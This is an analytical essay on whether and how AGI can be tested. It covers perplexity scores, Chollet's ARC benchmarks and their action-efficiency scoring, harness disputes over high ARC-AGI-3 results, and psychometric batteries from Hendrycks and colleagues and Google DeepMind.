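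He claims that no computer program can certify AGI. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs. Suppose a certifier could read any agent's code and correctly decide whether the agent was AGI. For any computation, someone could write an agent that runs the computation first and, if it finishes, then behaves exactly like a known AGI. This agent would be AGI only if the computation finishes, so by judging the agent, the certifier could determine whether the computation finishes. No program can do that for every computation, so the certifier can't exist.

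But Majumdar's own definition gives agents a limited budget. An agent that must act within an hour can't wait for an arbitrary computation to finish, so this construction fails. A tester can find out whether a program gives a certain answer within a thousand steps by running it for that long. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, the tester could in principle run the agent on every task, although this might take longer than the age of the universe. An infinite set of tasks might make the problem undecidable again, but that would need a different proof.

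Even if the theorem held, it would rule out only a certifier that reads code and is right about every possible agent. Similarly, no general method can determine whether every program will stop, but programmers can still prove that many particular programs do. Rice's theorem allows a certifier that is reliable whenever it approves an agent but sometimes gives no verdict. It also allows a tester to run the agent on random tasks and accept a small, known risk of error, as a factory does when it inspects a sample of its products.

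For the same reason, Majumdar goes too far when he calls predictions about the arrival of AGI category errors. His criticism is fair when a forecaster names no tasks. Marcus and Brundage named ten tasks, a date and a way to settle disputes, so people can reasonably put odds on their bet, whether or not they think the ten tasks amount to AGI.

### Perplexity as a common scale

Pachocki's proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* avoids most of this theory. He suggests that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

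Suppose a language model predicts each next word in a text that begins "She filled the" and continues "kettle and left". It gives "kettle" a probability of 1/2, "and" 1/4, and "left" 1/8. Reaching these probabilities from 1 takes 1, 2 and 3 halvings. The average, 2, is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is 2 to the power of this average, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave all three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

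This is also a measure of compression, because a program can store predictable text in fewer bits. Pachocki describes pretraining, the main stage of training, as building a compressor. He thinks later training mostly draws out abilities that are already there.

Pachocki argues for the measure by pointing to new abilities that have appeared as the score fell. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99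 to about 47% at 0.76.

The text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own computer code, which the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models learned from. The choice of text therefore affects the result much as the choice of reference machine does. A model that is excellent at code and mediocre at history could beat its rival on OpenAI's code but lose to it on history books.

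A good score also doesn't mean that a model is right. Google DeepMind researchers made this objection, PYMNTS reported. If a text repeats a popular mistake, a model improves its perplexity by predicting the mistake.

Perplexity also misses much of the recent progress, which is a more serious problem for a measure of general intelligence. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. Predicting text is also passive, since the model's guesses don't change what comes next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe preferred environments that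 respond to the examinee, because these also require planning.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because their models split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models each need 12 bits to encode the same 12 bytes of text. The first splits the text into three tokens, so it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. The second splits it into six, so it averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, even though it predicts the text no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which would be 1 for both models.

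Microsoft was able to compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models because they use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access to the text a special case. If OpenAI gave the text to every competitor, keeping it out of their training data would be harder, and a model that had memorized it would get an excellent score.

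Perplexity still looks useful for tracking one company's progress in pretraining, as long as the company keeps the text and tokens the same. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond them until they can monitor their models better. He has not said where the first limit should be. He says that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. No score on this scale marks the arrival of AGI, and nobody knows how far the score can fall, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable.

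## Can a test measure learning instead of stored skill?

Memorized text would distort a perplexity score, and the same worry applies to almost any test. When a system does a task well, the score doesn't show whether the system worked the task out or had practised on thousands like it. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this purpose, and the test is now in its third generation.

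### Skill that training can buy

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a person who plays chess well must have learned it, since nobody is born knowing the game, and that someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show that the program can learn, because its programmers may have written the skill into it.

Skill can also come from training data instead of programmers. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met with the right response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. This program would barely generalize, but it could master any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who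 were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which compares the skill a system reaches with what it already knew (its priors) and what it learned from along the way (its experience). Simplified a little, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures the last three quantities as shares of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share that the system contained from the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received in practice. Generalization difficulty is the share that nobody could derive from the system's starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in practice. If that simple program also does well in the final test,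 the task involves no generalization and counts for nothing.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.67. They would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent at this task.

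Nobody can calculate these shares exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's formula, they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that a test for human-like AI should use tasks that matter to people. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but his approach makes that choice explicit.

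The definition falls between the two main kinds. Like a capability definition, it places no conditions on a system's internal design, but a tester needs to know what the system contained before the test began. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that this is one manifestation of intelligence.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, would call a system AGI if it could learn everything that people can learn, just as efficiently. Its tests cover much less, targeting what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. Its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The gap changes as AI improves, so the foundation expects to keep making new tests. This approach is well suited to ruling AGI out but much less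 suited to certifying it, because the designers choose tasks that today's systems fail, and a later system may learn those tasks without being able to learn everything else that people can.

### Two generations of grid puzzles

Each task in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell fails the task. In a similar puzzle from a later, simpler collection, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

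Chollet kept 200 of the test's 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't write in the answers, and he gave only a few examples of each rule so that there was little to train on. The tasks contain no words or familiar pictures, and they assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added.

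Chollet's first human testing was limited to checking that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study that put average human accuracy at 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

Contest scores rose slowly at first. The 2020 winner got about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and the best score by 2023 was 30%. In 2024 the winner reached 53.5%, helped by extra training during the test. Then OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% on a different set of 100 tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives an estimated computing cost of $346,000 for that run, or $3,460 per task. With a cheaper setting, o3 got 75.7% for about $20 per task. These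 differences in cost matter a good deal if the test is meant to measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer reasoning, for example by combining several rules or giving symbols a meaning that the solver had to infer. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who needed about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 in the first version. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% with a fairly small model that had trained on artificial puzzles. Contest entries have a budget of only $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of the large companies' models.

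Chollet advised in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, but the grid puzzles turned out to be such tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC data, but it doesn't establish how much of the score came from practice.

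### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make practice and luck less useful. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Random play should almost never succeed beyond the easy first levels. The designers also tested whether one short program could solve two games, which would mean the games were too similar.

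In the human tests, 486 people tried 414 candidate games between them at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The often repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

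A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level the system completes, the scorer divides the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In the version of the official scorer that *VISTA* (2026) describes, a system that takes fewer actions than the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level. Later levels carry more weight, and doing well on the early levels can't make up for failing the last ones.

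Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5. A system matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed a level by their number of actions and uses the count from someone near the middle, such as the third of five. Because the ranking leaves out people who gave up, a system at the baseline is about as efficient as a typical *successful* beginner, which is a higher standard than a typical beginner.

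### 62.7% or 99.9%?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came in September 2026, less than six months after the launch.

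With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and when the conversation grows long, the software compresses the earlier part. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and total cost at four reasoning levels, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

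| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Extra reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move has to put effort into reconstructing it. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

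Neither percentage is the share of games solved. A system that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would also score about 63%.

The foundation had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that fitted some games, so a high score partly measured the researchers' intelligence. In April 2026 the foundation's policy was to test models with only a short common prompt for official scores, because it argued that a future AGI wouldn't need task-specific help.

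OpenAI objected in July that the official setup was handicapping its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

This objection is fair, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a memory setting is a different kind of help from a strategy for a particular game. The 99.9% result seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, provided the adapter contains nothing specific to the games.

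Astra's 62.7% is better for comparing models than the 99.9% it scored with a custom adapter. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the adapter as specific to OpenAI, so other companies' models can't run under identical conditions. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. Many news reports set the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. Compared like for like, Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

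Another software team, Strands Agents, says it scored 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence of how much a harness can add. The result probably comes from the public games, because outside teams generally have only those (*Schema*, 2026). The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such a score means little.

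### Which part of learning does the score measure?

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience within a game quite well, because a player learns by acting and the score falls with every extra action. It doesn't measure priors or count how much a player thinks. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 per game, including the bonus for solving it.

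The missing priors are a bigger problem. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. A large language model knows vastly more than core knowledge, but most of that knowledge is irrelevant to the games, and his formula barely penalizes it. Relevant practice matters much more. A company could train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same style, and the model would then need few actions in a new one because it had already learned what such games are like. The foundation says its official results are for systems without special preparation, but it can't confirm this without seeing the training data. Either much better learning or practice on similar games could explain the jump from under 1% to 62.7%.

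Specialized programs have already achieved modest scores. A month-long contest in 2025 used an early preview of the games, with three of them hidden. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up kept a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. The foundation describes both as informed search, in which a program explores as much as it can to try to find a winning combination. The preview games differed from the final set, so these scores can't be compared exactly with the language models' results, but they suggest that a system can score about 10% without anything like general intelligence. They are little evidence that such a system could get near 100%, which would require wasting very few moves.

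Accounts also differ on what makes the games hard. The foundation says the main challenge is reasoning, and notes that with the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 solved a game it had previously scored zero on, using the same grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines the scores. If that is right, some of the improvement since March may come from models reading the grids better.

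### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid shows that a system found a rule that works, but it may not be the rule the designer intended. In a 2025 study, Beger and colleagues tested o3 and two other models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about ideas such as "inside" and "above". They asked the models to state the rule as well as draw the answer, and compared those rules with the ones people had given for the same puzzles.

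When the models received the grids as numbers and could use a programming tool, o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, slightly more than people, who got 73%. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong rule or one that the designers hadn't intended. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules people gave.

In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The rule fit all the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

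When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, accuracy alone would have *underestimated* what it had understood. Only 29.2% of its grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

An unintended rule can still come from good reasoning. Chollet's definition doesn't require a system to think in human concepts, and people who saw numbers instead of pictures might also have used some of these shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. But a rule based on arbitrary colour numbers is likely to fail when the numbers change, so the model has learned something narrower than its score suggests. The study also used old models, and ConceptARC is easier than the official tests.

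A follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It was based on the idea that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. For each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, recognize valid examples, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The five models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8%.

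Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers report a baseline that allows for this, but they didn't give the five tasks to a representative group of people, so we don't know how far people's scores would fall. Their most telling result is that models often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly. If a person did that, we would doubt that they had understood the rule.

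### Search, and what a perfect score would prove

Pfister and Jud raised a more basic objection in 2025, after o3's success. They argued that a fairly small set of operations, such as mirroring or recolouring, is enough to build every rule in ARC-AGI-1, and that a solver can check a candidate rule against the example pairs before submitting an answer. A system with enough computing power can therefore try huge numbers of combinations and keep one that fits. Drawing on Chollet's own interpretation of o3, they concluded that it scored well by using stored knowledge and computing power in this way.

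Most real problems don't allow practice without consequences. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot can practice in a simulation only if its makers already understand the situation well enough to simulate it.

ARC-AGI-3 answers much of this objection. It supplies no worked examples, the player has to discover the goal, and every trial uses up an action. A system can still search internally, since thinking doesn't count as an action, but first it has to learn how the game works. According to ARC Prize, Astra did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of play. This is close to what the designers wanted to see. The games are still easier than real life, because they have only a handful of controls and never change while the player is thinking.

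Pfister and Jud reject Chollet's focus on human tasks and would prefer a test with far more varied worlds, such as a simulated Mars where the system has to build a shelter, or a gas planet in four dimensions. Such a test would be harder to train for, but its designers would have to decide which worlds to include and how often, and that choice could affect how systems rank, as it does with Legg and Hutter's formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the opposite worry about ARC, that it may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle.

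In 2019 Chollet predicted that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and compared it to the hopes of the 1970s that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. He also conceded that he had not established the test's validity. The foundation now points out that ARC-AGI-1 registered the arrival of reasoning models, which went on to become useful coding tools. This is some evidence that the scores track something important, but it is a single episode and doesn't show that a system with a high score has general learning ability.

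Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. His colleague Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Both statements can be true because the foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn, and ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of game.

Under the same definition, the evidence would be stronger if designers tried hard and repeatedly failed to find new tasks that untrained people learn easily and AI systems don't. Any remaining gap would then be hard to distinguish from zero. But the evidence would be only as good as the search, and designers who tried only games on a screen could miss gaps elsewhere.

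## Can tests of human ability be given to machines?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns one kind of game. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring a much wider range of abilities in people and working out which ones are correlated. Two recent proposals for an AGI test use this work. Both rely on the assumption that tests of memory or reasoning in people also measure those abilities in machines.

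### A map of human abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this pattern. Later psychologists gave many tests to the same people and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores were closely correlated. If vocabulary predicts general knowledge better than it predicts skill at rotating shapes in one's head, then vocabulary and general knowledge probably share something that mental rotation lacks.

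Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results in three levels. The top level is g, the middle level contains broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. Since about 2000, most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed this theory.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". Its more than thirty authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, who has written extensively on the theory. The test divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI. Physical skills earn no points, because the group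 wanted to measure the mind separately from the quality of its sensors and motors.

The definition lists tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time and rephrase them to catch a system that has memorized the answers. This makes the test hard to train for but somewhat less reliable, because two testers may choose different questions and grade the answers differently. The group accepts that people will arrive at their own estimates.

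Full marks are also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions include a calculus problem and one about the poses of Greek and Roman statues, and many graduates would struggle with both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every part of the test.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

The table gives the points for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with one example task for each domain.

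| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
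| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It also got none of the four retrieval points for avoiding made-up facts. One question in that part of the test is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

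These results cover only two models, and GPT-5 is no longer near the frontier. Later scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Jensen Huang announced AGI that September, Marcus could have scored GPT-6 Astra on a test he helped to write. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for pointing to the ten tasks in his bet instead. The two tests do set very different standards, since a model can get 100% on the battery without being able to write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

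### Averages and gaps

The total is the sum of ten domain scores, each out of ten, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, while another scores 81% in all ten. Both total 81 out of 100, an arithmetic mean of 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0% for the first system and 81% for the second.

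Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter average. He starts from a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For scores of 90% and 10%, the three means are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages the means over all p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58%, its total in the first version of the definition.

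Fourati's motive is sensible, because a good memory for facts doesn't help someone who forgets every conversation. But the stricter numbers depend on choices that have little to do with the models. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because one of its scores is zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the mean above zero. If he had used 1% of full marks, the result would have been about 39%. The battery is scored in whole points, so it can't show which of these tiny scores is closer to the model's actual ability.

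The way the domains are divided matters even more. If storage and retrieval were a single memory domain, GPT-5 would score 20% on it. The geometric mean of the profile in the table, now over nine domains, would then rise from zero to about 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%. GPT-5 also scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement, but those zeros have little effect because they are part of a larger domain for hearing. Fourati calculates that stricter averaging *within* the domains would lower the hearing score from 60% to almost zero.

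Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to what its Pro and High versions score on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage of grid puzzles and an average over ten abilities are in different units, so the two numbers needn't match even if both measures are good.

A geometric mean would also give odd results for people. A profoundly deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing and therefore overall, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Some gaps severely impair all other abilities and others don't, and a formula that treats the ten domains alike can't account for this difference.

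The choice of average does not affect whether a system is certified as AGI, because the definition requires 100%, and a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% whichever average is used. The choice matters when describing a system as halfway to AGI, or when comparing two systems whose abilities are uneven across domains.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a different scheme in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wanted to cover more of human cognition than earlier tests had, and to compare systems with measured human performance. One co-author, Shane Legg, had earlier tried to define intelligence with a single formula.

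They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't list mathematics separately. They also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both groups drew on research into human cognition, but their lists of ten differ.

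The test has three stages. First, a system attempts a broad set of tasks, several for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent organization should check both the tasks and the results. Then a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers build the system's cognitive profile by working out what percentage of these people it beats on each of the ten faculties.

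A percentile is easier to interpret than a score of seven out of ten, but the pass mark is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the proportion is higher. It would be one in eleven if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve.

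Whether a system that lags behind people on one faculty can match the generality of human intelligence depends on how far behind it is. Someone slightly below the median in attention has an ordinary mind, but someone who can't form new memories has a severe disability. Burnell and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that lagging on even one faculty clearly shows that a system can't match that generality.

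The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. They found that good benchmarks already existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but found large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said they were working with academics to build private tests. So far there is little public sign of a finished set of tests, or of a complete profile for a real system.

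*Gubernaut* (2026) describes a software layer that regulates an AI agent's behaviour, and uses the ten faculties to specify which parts of the agent the layer affects. Its developers compare the agent with and without the layer, and claim measured results for two faculties. This is a reasonable use of the vocabulary, but it doesn't compare the agent with people.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

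The two proposals would probably give different results for a system that writes notes to itself and searches them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may be fed an enormous amount of text at once, and one that recalls facts unreliably may be allowed to search for them. They argue that these workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

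Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it stores information. But they caution that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They say people taking the test should at least have the same tools.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues more strongly for letting models use tools during tests. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

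Greg Brockman also cared little where a system keeps its memories. A tester could settle much of this without deciding what real memory is, because a test that lasts for weeks will show whether notes fail as the context builds up. If the system still remembers what it needs, a definition based on capability seems to give no reason to mark it down.

### The same test can measure something else

Psychologists trust short tests, such as repeating digits backwards, because people who do well on them also tend to do well on many other things. Repeating digits backwards takes only a couple of minutes and is of no use in itself. The evidence that links it to other abilities comes from people, and a machine may have quite different strengths, so the same score may mean something else for a machine.

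GPT-4 got full marks for writing but zero for the simplest part of reading, which includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". A person who can write a clear essay can almost always spell "door", so a psychologist could safely infer one skill from the other. That inference fails for GPT-4, which scored zero because it receives text in tokens, not letter by letter. The score is therefore little evidence about its grasp of language.

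GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored three points out of ten for speed, although they can read and write much faster than people. They lost points on tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a mouse, which they did slowly or not at all. Some psychologists have linked quick reactions in people to the efficiency of the brain, but a model's reaction time can change when its owner runs it on faster computers, even though the model stays the same.

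Tests of human ability can still be useful for machines. If a user needs an assistant that remembers yesterday's conversation, a failure to remember it matters whatever the cause. Problems arise when testers infer a broad ability from performance on the task, and then use that ability to predict performance in untested situations. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to real-world performance.

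### Is there a general factor among models?

Researchers can check part of this by treating AI models as if they were people taking a battery of tests. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, there is a general factor among models too.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor. Krakauer reports that they analysed 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and that this factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. In people the figure is usually 40–60%. The finer structure of the scores was less like that found in people. They had sorted the benchmarks into four broad abilities, but beyond the general factor they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the benchmarks showed achievement, or what models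 had learned in training, and gave little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

To see how the factor changed over time, Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores.

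Much of this could be due to models improving over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore estimated the trend for each benchmark and measured how far each model was above or below it. The factor shrank to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive, so models that were good for their time on one benchmark were usually good for their time on the others.

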